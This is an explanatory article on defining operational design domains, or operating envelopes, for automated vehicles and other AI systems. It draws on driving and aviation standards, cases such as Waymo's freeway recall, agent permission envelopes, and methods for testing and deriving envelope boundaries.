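# Using a defined operating envelope to identify risks and choose safety mitigations for AI systems

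## What an operating envelope is

An operating envelope is a written statement of the conditions in which a system is designed to work safely. Engineers in automated driving call it the operational design domain (ODD), and most of the written guidance on it comes from their field. For a car, the conditions include road type, weather, speed and time of day. For an AI system that reads X-rays, they might include the age of the patients, the make of the scanner and whether a radiologist looks at the result. Developers and auditors (the people who check a developer's claims) use the statement to work out which dangers to look for and which protections the system needs.

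A regulator can allow a system in one setting and ban it in another, as California did with Waymo's robotaxis. On November 11, 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to keep its driverless cars off freeways, according to *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026). Three of the cars had driven into an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were setting up a blockade on Interstate 280. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", but the cars continued to carry passengers on surface streets.

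Waymo had already tried to address the problem. It paused freeway trips in several cities in May, and in June it recalled 3,871 of its driving systems because they could enter closed freeway construction zones, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026), the US federal road-safety regulator. After the California order, Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none of which hurt anyone.

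Waymo also says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure and the regulator's order can both be right, because a fleet's average across all its driving can be excellent while one kind of road stays dangerous. Calling a system "safe" is therefore not much use without specifying where and when.

### From automated driving to AI in general

Most later documents repeat the definition of an operational design domain (ODD) from J3016, a standard of the engineering association SAE International. J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". The British Standards Institution (BSI) glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the 2018 wording, with a note that the conditions include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence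 or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics.

J3016 is better known for its levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), but a level only specifies who does the driving. Two cars can both be Level 4, meaning that they need no human to take over, and only one of them may be able to drive at night. ASAM, an industry standards body, gives the examples of a low-speed shuttle whose operational design domain (ODD) is a set of fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system whose ODD is a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions only. An ODD can also include conditions that change from week to week. An international vocabulary for transport systems illustrates the term with a freeway feature that works only in slow traffic, in fair weather and on roads "not under construction".

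*A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), a report for NHTSA, sorted driving conditions into six top-level categories, including physical infrastructure, from which testers could build scenarios. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) then published a common taxonomy and format as standard 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023). It defines the ODD as the set of conditions within which a system can drive "safely", a word that the SAE definition lacks. It also distinguishes the ODD, which specifies a product, from the target operational domain, which is the real-world conditions of the place where the system will work, and from the current operational domain, which is the conditions around the car at a given moment. ISO expects that in practice no ODD will cover everything that happens in the target domain, and the developer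 has to add protections for the conditions outside the ODD.

ISO drew on PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020, for its standard. BSI (2025) has since rewritten PAS 1883 as a practical guide to that standard, adding examples and removing the content that the standard replaced.

The term is fairly settled, but the practice is less so. *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (Hillen, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed standards, industry reports and research, and found few established methods for writing a good operational design domain (ODD) or for managing changes to one. It also concluded that a single description can't serve all the engineering purposes ODDs are now used for. Anyone who applies the idea to other kinds of AI is therefore adopting a method that car makers are still working out.

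In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a 2023 paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf proposed adapting the operational design domain (ODD) for AI systems in general. She objected that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties and ignore the conditions of its use. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city roads or in a storm, and she saw no reason why other AI systems should be different. She compared this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Her version of the ODD replaces road and weather categories with ones that apply to AI systems more broadly, such as the application and the people involved.

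Trail of Bits published the paper on March 7, 2023. It appeared on arXiv only in June 2026, still dated 2023, so the general-purpose models it mentions are GPT-3, Bard and others of that generation. Some later work uses the idea. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) makes defining the ODD one of the two main steps towards a responsible system, and lists the system's tasks, its location and the regulations that apply there among the factors to consider.

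### Hazard, harm and risk

Khlaaf takes her vocabulary from system safety engineering, and the words have narrower meanings there than in ordinary speech.

A hazard is a condition that can lead a system to cause harm, meaning damage to health, life, property or the environment. A driverless car moving through a closed lane where people are working is a hazard. Waymo's cars had eleven closed-lane incidents in about six weeks, and the regulator acted even though none caused harm. Safety engineers also generally prefer to start from hazards, partly because, as Khlaaf notes, it is often hard to determine how an individual failure relates to an accident. Computer security specialists use "threat" to mean an event that could compromise a system's data or availability, often because of an attacker. A threat can also be a hazard if the compromised system could then hurt someone.

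Risk combines a hazard's probability and severity. Khlaaf gives the example of a language model that produces biased text which disproportionately harms or benefits certain groups. She rates the severity as critical, because the text could lead to mental or physical injury to several people, and the likelihood as occasional, which means a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. Safety engineers often combine the two ratings into a label called a hazard risk index. On the scale that Khlaaf adapts from a US military standard, severity runs from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 and frequency from A (frequent) to E, so the biased text would be a 2C. The label's reliability depends on both estimates, and Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating the probability of failure in an AI system is an open problem.

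A mitigation is a specific action that lowers the probability or severity of a hazard. Waymo has used two different kinds in its recalls. On the day it filed the freeway recall, it filed a second because its cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault it had already fixed in software. It has no such fix yet for closed freeway lanes, so for now it keeps the cars off freeways altogether. This makes the envelope smaller but doesn't fix the weakness in the driving software. Rivers notes that Waymo handled a recall over flooded roads the same way earlier in the year.

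Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation. Taking the cars off freeways removes the hazard there, but city streets have roadworks too, so some risk presumably remains. Khlaaf's risk assessment template has columns for the index before and after mitigation, and the assessor is supposed to recalculate and repeat until "all undesirable risk is eliminated". How much risk can remain under that rule depends on what counts as undesirable. Elsewhere she uses the more modest British formula that developers should reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, which allows some to remain.

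### System requirements and safety requirements

Mitigations have to be turned into safety requirements, which are demands on the system that an engineer can implement and a tester can check. Safety requirements differ from system requirements, which describe what the system is for.

Khlaaf illustrates the difference between a system requirement and a safety requirement with a car approaching a turn. The system requirement is that the car shall get into the appropriate lane, which it can meet even by cutting across in front of a bus. The safety requirement is that the car shall not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make any other road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. For braking, this means losing about 7 km/h every second, which testers can measure on a track.

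The words about legal speed set a small operating envelope of their own. The requirement as written doesn't cover a motorcyclist who comes up behind at well over the limit, even though the hazard is still there. Someone has to decide whether the car must handle speeding traffic, and on most real roads it would be odd to leave it out.

Khlaaf uses this example to argue more broadly that a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still cause harm. The harm may come from the intention itself, or from something that goes wrong on the way to fulfilling it. She accuses AI developers of overlooking this when they equate safety with alignment, the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match human values. She considers alignment a kind of system requirement, since it states what people want from the system, and argues that even a well-meant system needs a separate risk assessment.

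Many AI researchers count alignment as part of safety because a system pursuing goals nobody wanted would be a source of harm, possibly the worst one. Khlaaf's distinction between the two is also less clear than she suggests, since she defines safety as preventing "undesirable" effects, and people's values determine what is undesirable. But her practical point holds however the terms are defined. A system with good goals can still misread an image from an unfamiliar scanner, and a list of its intended goals would not help an auditor discover that problem.

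### Features, capabilities and risk management

An operating envelope states the conditions in which a feature is designed to work, which a list of features can leave out. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) defines a driving feature as a function at a given level of automation within a particular operational design domain, so a single car may have several features, each with a different envelope. One of its examples is a traffic-jam feature that drives by itself in dense freeway traffic and relies on a human to take over when the traffic clears. A feature list might describe this only as "drives in traffic jams", but the envelope has to specify both the fully access-controlled freeway and the dense traffic, because the driver needs to know when the feature will stop driving.

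An operating envelope differs from a description of what a model can do. Khlaaf points out that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns and not what it learns, so developers cannot infer its abilities from the design. A chatbot that a company offers for drafting letters may well be able to suggest a dose of medicine, but the company would leave that use out of the envelope because nobody has shown that the chatbot does it safely. A model can also fail under conditions that its developers listed as acceptable.

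Risk management is an organisation's continuing effort to identify and handle all of its risks. There are international standards for it, including ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. A risk assessment is one part of that effort, a methodical study of the risks of a system, and the envelope sets the scope of the study. A company could have a good, certified risk-management process and still have no document where a hospital can find which patients the company's model is for.

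### The order of the work

ISO calls defining the ODD the first step in establishing what an automated driving system can do. The University of York's guidance on vehicles has the steps after that: show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, make sure that it detects when they no longer hold, and have it then reach a safe state or hand control back to a driver. If developers cannot show enough safety within the conditions they first wrote down, they may need to restrict them further, as Waymo has done with freeways. For AI systems in general the work goes in much the same order:

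1. Write the envelope in terms that someone can test.
2. Search it for hazards and rate the risk of each one.
3. Choose mitigations, turn them into safety requirements, and rate the residual risk.
4. Decide how the system or a person will notice an envelope exit, the moment when actual conditions cease to meet the stated ones, and what the fallback will be, such as stopping, refusing or handing over to a person.
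5. Gather evidence that the system is safe inside the envelope and that the fallback works when it leaves.

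## Writing an envelope that can be tested

Two people who look at the same situation should be able to agree, without talking to each other, on whether it is inside the envelope. To make that possible, the author names the attributes that matter (rainfall, say, or a patient's age), gives each one a range or a list of permitted values, states what is excluded, and adds a rule for combining the answers. The simplest rule is that every condition must hold. If x is a situation and c₁ to cₙ are the conditions, then:

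x is inside the envelope if and only if c₁(x) and c₂(x) and … and cₙ(x) are all true.

A situation is outside the envelope if it fails any of the envelope's conditions. If a car's envelope is dry motorways at up to 110 km/h, driving on a wet motorway is outside it, even at 60 km/h.

An envelope can't include "normal weather" as a condition, because no measurement settles whether the weather is normal. The first edition of PAS 1883, BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), defines such terms with numbers. Light rain is less than 2.5 mm an hour, and heavy rain is 7.6 to 50 mm an hour. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux of ambient light, and night means less than 1 lux. A rainfall figure can still be too vague, because rain varies within seconds and over tens of metres, so BSI also requires the envelope's writer to state the period and area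 over which the rainfall is averaged. Snowfall is so hard to measure that BSI uses visibility instead, and snow counts as heavy when a person can see less than half a kilometre.

"Customer service" is too vague a description of a chatbot's purpose to test against. It clearly covers a refund for a broken kettle, but it is unclear whether it covers a customer who got a shock from the kettle and asks whether to see a doctor. A testable version would list the kinds of request the chatbot handles, the languages, the largest refund it can grant, and the topics it must avoid, such as medical advice. Someone would still have to judge whether a given message asks for medical advice. The developer can reduce disagreement about this with worked examples, and can measure what remains by having two reviewers sort the same messages.

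Writers can easily slip back into vagueness. One of BSI's own sample envelopes, from an off-road trial at London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, sets firm limits for wind (15 metres per second) and rain (10 mm an hour) but allows standing water in "small depths only", with no figure. The prose version of the same envelope allows standing water without any depth limit.

### Lists of attributes

Authors don't have to start from a blank page. ISO sorts the attributes of a driving environment into three groups:

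- Scenery elements have a fixed location. They include zones, junctions, special structures such as bridges and tunnels, temporary structures, and the drivable area, which has its own sub-lists for road type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface.
- Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and data connections.
- Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself.

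Anyone who uses an attribute from the list has to supply an objective way to measure it. ISO also has a rule that permitting a general attribute permits everything beneath it. A developer who writes "rain" has promised that the car can handle a cloudburst, and if it can only manage light rain, the envelope has to say so. Similarly, everything inside a zone is permitted unless the author excludes it, so a short envelope is often very broad.

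Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, list factors well beyond maps and weather. A post drawn from the paper, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, includes local customs for negotiating who goes first, delays in communication links, the age of the map data, and equipment limits, such as the minimum light a camera needs. The post also shows why a circle on a map is a poor envelope. A circle with a four-mile radius around downtown Pittsburgh would include Canton Avenue, which is so steep that cars slide down it in winter.

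The same list covers how often each element is likely to occur and which ones are "rare but in-scope", with toll booths and police traffic stops as examples. An author thinking of typical trips may forget these, and testers who sample such trips will rarely encounter them. But a robotaxi can't simply exclude the police, as Waymo's recall over hand signals shows. If the envelope marks such events as in scope, testers know they have to stage them.

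### Conditions that interact

Two conditions can each be acceptable alone but unsafe together. BSI warns developers about combinations such as heavy rain with a strong breeze, and its sample envelopes show how a checklist can leave out such combinations. The checklist entry for motorways is "Yes", but the prose version of the same envelope ends with an exception that rules out motorways in rainfall. A tester with only the checklist would approve the car for motorways in the rain.

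An exception like this still fits the rule that every condition must hold, because "not both motorway and rain" is just one more condition. Other attributes have limits that depend on one another. ISO's example is a car with a maximum speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. (BSI's 2020 text has the same two numbers in miles per hour, so it pays to check the units.)

Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, automated the check. Their tool translates an envelope and a description of the current situation into logic, then passes both to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together. Their main example is a parking assistant with this envelope:

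(length over 12 m and on a curve) and not ((puddle or snow) and (on the shoulder or partly in the car's lane))

The envelope allows a space that is snow-covered or on the shoulder, but not both. A 13-metre space on a curve that is both makes the second half false, so the solver reports that the situation doesn't satisfy the envelope. If someone clears the snow, the same space is inside the envelope. The solver can also detect an envelope that contradicts itself, which no situation could satisfy. However, it can't check whether a space is actually snow-covered. If a camera system misclassifies snow as pale concrete, the solver's answer will be wrong even though its logic is correct.

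Checking is also quick. Rafie and colleagues checked up to 5,000 situations against an envelope with 1,000 variables, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. Thinking of the combinations to check is harder. Twenty attributes make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, more than an author is likely to consider one by one.

### Formats that a computer can read

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns ISO's list into a set of templates written in Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuration files. Each attribute has a type and, where it makes sense, a range. For example, a lane is between 2.7 and 3.2 metres wide, and the speed limit can't exceed 30. When the researchers entered a speed limit of 31, the program showed an error at the faulty line instead of producing the envelope. The direction of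 travel has no default, so whoever writes the envelope has to choose left or right.

Many other attributes have defaults, which save work on a list as long as ISO's. But they can also introduce claims nobody consciously made. If the writer never thinks about lane width, the envelope will still contain a figure of 2.7 metres. Skoglund and colleagues judged that their format only partly met their own criteria for human readability, tracing safety requirements and supporting testing.

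On April 3, 2025, ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a common standard for exchanging envelopes between companies. An author can write an envelope as structured text, as a spreadsheet or in a language for driving scenarios, and software can translate between these formats.

An earlier ASAM concept paper compares the ODD of a car with that of a city. The city has cyclists, dense traffic, fog and snow, none of which the car's ODD covers, so the car may not drive itself there. City traffic also moves at up to 60 km/h, while the car can only do 50. ASAM points out that this difference isn't a problem in itself, because the car has to cope with other vehicles at 60 but doesn't have to keep up with them. A program that only compared the two numbers would have raised a false alarm, so someone still has to know what each attribute means. A hospital could compare a model's envelope with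 its own patients in much the same way.

ASAM also requires that every situation be classed as either inside or outside the envelope, so developers must settle borderline cases in advance. One of its examples defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm an hour with drops over 1 mm across. BSI defines it differently, but which definition a developer picks matters little as long as the envelope includes it.

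### Attributes that nobody listed

An envelope must give a status to every attribute on its list, but the list itself is never finished. Koopman and Fratrik describe their own list as "unlikely to be complete", and ASAM accepts that an envelope can only be complete relative to some list.

If the author doesn't mention an attribute that is on the list, a permissive envelope allows it and a restrictive one excludes it. ASAM recommends considering the restrictive default for the envelope as a whole, and Skoglund and colleagues adopted it. This default is safer because an oversight makes the envelope too small instead of too large.

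The restrictive default is less helpful for an attribute that isn't on the list. ASAM quotes a British design study's argument that such an attribute is clearly outside the envelope, because developers can't have designed the system for something they didn't foresee. Taken literally, this would put every real street outside, because every street has some attribute that no list includes. A person has to judge whether the new attribute matters, because the car's software has no variable for it. The default may help settle who was responsible after an accident, but it gives no warning beforehand.

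Testing may not reveal an attribute that the envelope's author overlooked. Ryan and McDermid (2024) observe in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that people write these descriptions from their own understanding of what varies, and that the descriptions then shape data collection and testing. The test set is therefore likely to omit the same attribute, which is one argument for inferring boundaries from data instead.

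### Envelopes for AI agents

A car's envelope mostly describes its surroundings, because a car's only job is to drive. An AI agent, a system that acts through software tools, can do many different things in the same surroundings. For example, a bank's agent that can read a customer's record may also be able to close the account. An agent's envelope therefore has to list permitted actions as well as conditions.

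Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, warns against defining an agent's role in loose everyday language. Without explicit boundaries, an agent may fall back on general knowledge and access systems outside its role. If an accident follows, nobody can tell whether the model reasoned badly or its manager never set the rules. Park proposes a written "job description" that sets out the agent's authority, its working context and how to judge its results. The proposal's support so far consists of two worked scenarios, on business travel and equipment maintenance.

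*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Luong Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an Agent Operational Envelope with five parts. The paper's example is an agent that looks for money laundering at a US financial firm.

| Part | What it contains | Anti-money-laundering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permission boundary (Π) | Actions the agent may take | Flag suspicious activity, file reports on large cash transactions or suspicious activity, escalate; no loan approvals or trades |
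| Domain scope (Σ) | Subjects it may reason about | Money-laundering rules, customer identity checks, sanctions |
| Safety properties (Φ) | Statements that must always hold | Never tell customers that a suspicious-activity report names them; always verify identity before account access |
| Governance constraints (Γ) | Regulations that limit its decisions | US financial regulations and official guidance |
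| Autonomy level (Λ) | How far it may act alone | L2: acts within its bounds, escalates when unsure |

The autonomy levels run from L0, where a person approves every action, through L1, where a person approves the plan, to L3, where the agent acts alone and reports afterwards.

The compliance rule looks at the record of what the agent did, step by step. Write sᵢ for the state of affairs at step i and aᵢ for the action. The run complies if, at every step:

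- aᵢ is in Π, so the action is permitted;
- the subject matter of sᵢ is within Σ;
- every safety property in Φ holds in sᵢ;
- every regulation in Γ holds for sᵢ and aᵢ together.

As with a car, every condition must hold, but here the conditions are checked at each step, so one forbidden action makes the whole run non-compliant. The rule omits one of the five parts, the autonomy level. An L2 agent that filed a report when it should have escalated could therefore still pass, unless the author also wrote the duty to escalate into Φ or Γ.

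Some duties also can't be checked one step at a time. Luong Tuan and Sanyal give the rule that an agent must eventually file a report whenever a transaction exceeds $10,000. They propose expressing it in a logic with operators for time. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that hasn't filed yet is never in breach. A testable version would require the agent to file within a set number of days.

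An envelope needs to describe an agent's surroundings as well as list its actions. Luong Tuan and Sanyal also ran a screening agent in shadow mode at a Vietnamese bank. Screening names was the agent's intended task, but it missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Their example envelope has no entry for the language or script of the names, which matters about as much for this kind of agent as rain does for a car. If an envelope listed Vietnamese names, testers would at least know to try some.

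The pilot study tested the narrower idea of generating test scenarios from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, concepts and rules. The same ontology can supply the agent's envelope. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 1,800 scenarios for five combinations of industry and country, using four methods. With plain prompting, it received only the agent's role and the industry. The persona-based method paired each of five invented users with each of six kinds of scenario. Retrieval-augmented prompting added unstructured passages from the ontology, and the last method supplied the ontology in structured form but held back 30% of the regulatory rules.

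Scenarios from the structured ontology covered 48.3% of a checklist of 125 regulatory requirements, against 33.1% for the persona-based ones. This difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons and persisted when two other models wrote the scenarios. But personas were a weak baseline, since they covered less than plain prompting, which reached about 41%. Retrieval reached 45%, and the ontology's lead over plain prompting and retrieval was not significant after correction (p = 0.243 and p = 1.0). The researchers also planted 25 faults in the agents. In the main run, the ontology's scenarios caught 40% of them, the lowest share of the four methods, while retrieval caught 57%. The ontology's share rose to 51% and 56% with the other two models.

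There are further reasons for caution, most of which Luong Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge. The model that wrote the main set of scenarios also judged them. One author designed both the ontology and the checklist, and Luong Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. The tests don't cover a regulation missing from the ontology, just as they wouldn't cover an unlisted attribute of a road. Their framework requires 95% coverage before it certifies an agent, about twice what the best method achieved. The pilot compared ways of writing tests, so it provides no evidence about whether a written envelope makes an agent safer.

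### An example: a skin-lesion triage tool

Suppose that a company has built a tool to help doctors decide which skin lesions need a specialist. (The company and the tool are invented.) Someone at the clinic photographs a mole through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light that is held against the skin. The tool then suggests an urgent referral, a routine referral or none. The company's first description is "for use in primary care with standard equipment", which is no better than "normal weather". Its second attempt is an envelope:

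| Attribute | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Aged 18 or over on the day of the photograph | Under 18 |
| Setting | Primary-care clinic | Hospital, pharmacy, home |
| Camera | Corvane D2 dermatoscope (an invented model) | Any other device, including a phone |
| Skin type | All six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from the palest skin to the darkest | None |
| Site | Skin | Any lesion that touches a nail or a mucous membrane, such as the lining of the mouth |
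| Review | A doctor reads every output before anyone acts on it | Any output that no doctor reads |
| Action | Show a suggestion to the doctor | Send a referral, contact the patient, close the case |

A case is inside the envelope only if every row holds. A 52-year-old's forearm mole is inside if it is photographed in the clinic with the D2 and reviewed by a doctor, but outside if it is photographed with a phone, however good the picture is. The word "touches" is there because "no nail lesions" would leave people arguing about whether to exclude a dark patch that starts beside the nail and runs under it.

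The row for skin type excludes nothing, which probably makes it the company's biggest promise. Under ISO's rule for general attributes, "all types" is a claim about each of the six types. If the company has few images of the darkest skin, it must either find more evidence or narrow the envelope, which would deny the tool to patients with the darkest skin.

The draft lists no interacting conditions because nobody has looked for them yet. It also omits tattoos and biopsy scars. The company may say that anything unlisted is outside the envelope, but the tool will still make a suggestion if someone photographs a tattooed mole.

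## The stated envelope and the model's actual limits

People describe an envelope in words such as "fog" or "night", but an image model receives only numbers for the colour and brightness of each pixel. It has learned from examples which patterns in those numbers go with which answers, and the patterns may not correspond to the conditions the words describe. A model could give the right answer for a foggy picture and the wrong one for a clear picture with a little electronic noise.

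### Ryan and McDermid's argument

Ryan and McDermid think that this mismatch undermines the usual way of testing. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The written envelope shapes data collection and testing.
2. The model is actually reliable in a different region, because it works on arrays of numbers and has no understanding of the situation they represent.
3. Testers who follow the written envelope will therefore miss some of the places where the model fails.
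4. If they take good results as proof that the model is safe throughout the envelope, their confidence is false.

The first step is hard to dispute, since standards call for developers to work this way. Ryan and McDermid also accept that it suits conventional machinery. An engineer can build a part for a range of temperatures, a simple sensor can check that the temperature is within that range, and a human operator understands the conditions much as the designers did.

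The paper gives two examples for the second step. In one, the object detector YOLOv5 labelled a piece of street art as a bus. In the other, a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost information about the pedestrian's path. Both show models failing where a person wouldn't, but two failures can't show how much the regions differ. "A pedestrian pushing a bicycle" is also easy to put into words, so a better list might have been enough in Tempe.

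Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) provide stronger support in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They trained a small YOLOv5 model to find the runway in pictures from a landing approach, then artificially degraded 2,212 test pictures. The model got 20% of the original pictures wrong, compared with 29% under the heaviest fog, 32% under the lightest random speckle and 82% under the heaviest speckle. The fog was computer-generated, and its levels aren't on the same scale as those of the speckle, but a tester with only a list of weather conditions would have missed the larger increase in errors.

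The last two steps of the argument depend on how people test the system. A large random sample of real operating conditions gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate, however those conditions are described. The argument is strongest when failures are rare or cluster in a kind of input that nobody thought to include.

### Probing the model for its limits

Ryan and McDermid propose that developers use the human description to design the system, then "interrogate" the trained model to find out where it actually works. Safety engineers could then analyse a revised description that includes the gaps. Developers would retrain the model only if a gap posed a severe risk and there was no better mitigation. Ryan and McDermid expect that tightening the written envelope or adding more data would at best fill a few more gaps.

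They foresee two main difficulties. Somebody has to translate what the probing finds into real-world terms, and each retraining may move the limits, which would mean starting the safety analysis again. Their short position paper includes no experiment, and they say they are "unsure how feasible such an approach would be".

Researchers have since built some of the parts. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) searches outwards from each test case for the smallest change that makes a code-writing model fail. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) defines a "competence envelope" as the operating conditions in which a model's predictions and their explanations both stay reliable. It measures those conditions along four axes: drift, scarcity, contamination and degraded resources.

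Both methods reintroduce a human description, because somebody has to choose the axes or decide what counts as a small change. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) relies less on such choices. Its algorithm uses data to learn where a model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy, instead of checking groups chosen beforehand. A search for the worst region will always find something, so the researchers repeated the search on 20 random permutations for each combination of dataset and model they audited. Regions found in the real data had clearly larger gaps between confidence and accuracy than those found in the permuted data. The translation problem remains, though, because an auditor can't write a region of learned coordinates into an envelope until somebody works out what its members have in common.

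### Three questions about one input

It helps to ask separately whether an input is inside the envelope, whether it resembles the training data, and whether the model handles it correctly.

"Out of distribution" properly refers only to the second question, but Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, also apply it to inputs outside the envelope. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), a paper on aviation, calls an input "in-distribution" if it fits the function the designers intended. Readers should therefore check which meaning a writer intends.

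Hodge and colleagues illustrate the differences with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. Chinese signs are outside the envelope, so the remedy is to keep the car out of China. The model may also miss a rare European sign, which is inside the envelope, because few training pictures show it. Developers can fix this by collecting more pictures of that sign. If the model misses a sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, they can change how the model trains.

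The runway experiment shows how often the answers disagree. Dario and colleagues counted a picture as inside the envelope if the aircraft was within a "landing cone", which required it to be at most 3 nautical miles from the runway and banked by no more than 10 degrees, among other conditions. They judged resemblance to the training pictures by brightness, colour saturation, irregularity and the number of edges. The figures below follow from the rates they report for the undamaged test pictures.

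| | Resembles the training pictures | Unlike the training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the envelope** | Example: a level approach in ordinary light. 65% of pictures; model wrong on 20% of them | Example: a level approach in an unusually bright picture. 14% of pictures; model wrong on 20% |
| **Outside the envelope** | Example: an aircraft banked by 15 degrees in ordinary light. 16% of pictures; model wrong on 21% | Example: an aircraft banked by 15 degrees in an unusually bright picture. 5% of pictures; model wrong on 28% |

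The model was right about most pictures in every cell and wrong about some, so all eight combinations of answers occurred. It was wrong on about 20% of the pictures inside the envelope and 22% of those outside, a surprisingly small difference. Only the last cell stands out, with a 28% error rate, but that figure is rough because the cell holds about a hundred pictures. The test of resemblance was also crude, since a picture from a steeply banked aircraft can have ordinary brightness and still look unlike anything in the training set.

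The training data may not match the envelope either. Only 64% of the 12,212 training pictures fell within the landing cone, and Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training the model. Without that check, a model can be trained on conditions outside its envelope. A runtime monitor that flags only inputs unlike the training data would then fail to flag those conditions.

### Aviation's data-centred reply

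Aviation engineers have tried to bring the envelope closer to what the model receives. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, give each layer of a system its own envelope and sort operational data by where it falls relative to those envelopes. In their example, the component that contains a model used during takeoff has to work at speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. Takeoffs below sea level provide too little data for training, so the model's envelope starts at 0 feet and the component has to keep inputs from lower takeoffs out of the model.

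| Category | Meaning | Example for the takeoff model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Ordinary data in the interior | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that can occur | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Outlier | Outside the envelope, including corners that can't occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
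| Inlier | Inside only because of a data error | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet, entered as 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Inside only because the envelope lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

Engineers can use the categories to decide what to do with the data. They should test edge and corner cases deliberately, and they can catch some inliers by comparing independent sensors. When they find outliers, they should also check the envelope itself, because its limits may be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on takeoff, so either the system isn't meant for them or the limit is too low.

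Novelty is the category closest to Ryan and McDermid's worry. The example envelope lists speed and altitude but not air temperature. In warm air, the model therefore gives a response suited to Mach 0.225, and the speed and altitude values both look normal. Kaakai and colleagues point out that monitoring may never detect such data, because engineers who could detect it would already have added the missing parameter. They expect engineers to discover such data in testing, in a review of the envelope or in service.

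### Deriving an envelope from data

Engineers could also reverse the order and let the data draw the boundary. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, developed a way to do this at the German Aerospace Center. Each record in their data is a set of numbers, such as an aircraft's relative altitude and rate of climb, which the method treats as a point in space. It then works in six steps:

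1. Separate the acceptable records from any that are known to be outside, and set some of the acceptable ones aside for step 6.
2. Merge duplicates, so that a condition doesn't gain weight just because someone recorded it many times.
3. Put a bell-shaped bump around each remaining acceptable record. For record i, with value aᵢₖ for parameter k, the bump's height at a new point x is αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − aᵢₖ)² / vᵢₖ). The height is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The method sets vᵢₖ, the squared width, from the distances between neighbouring records, and isolated records get narrower bumps.
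4. Combine the N bumps into one score, α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)). Two bumps with a height of 0.5 at some point give it a score of 0.75.
5. Check the score at every record known to be outside. If it is too high, shrink the bump that contributes most, and repeat.
6. Use the records set aside in step 1 to choose a threshold. With 999 of them and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold is the 100th-lowest score. A new point is inside the envelope if it scores at least that much.

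The last step ensures that a future acceptable record has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold and being wrongly excluded, provided it comes from the same source as the records set aside. The procedure does not guarantee a similar limit on admitting bad conditions, except at the outside records checked in step 5.

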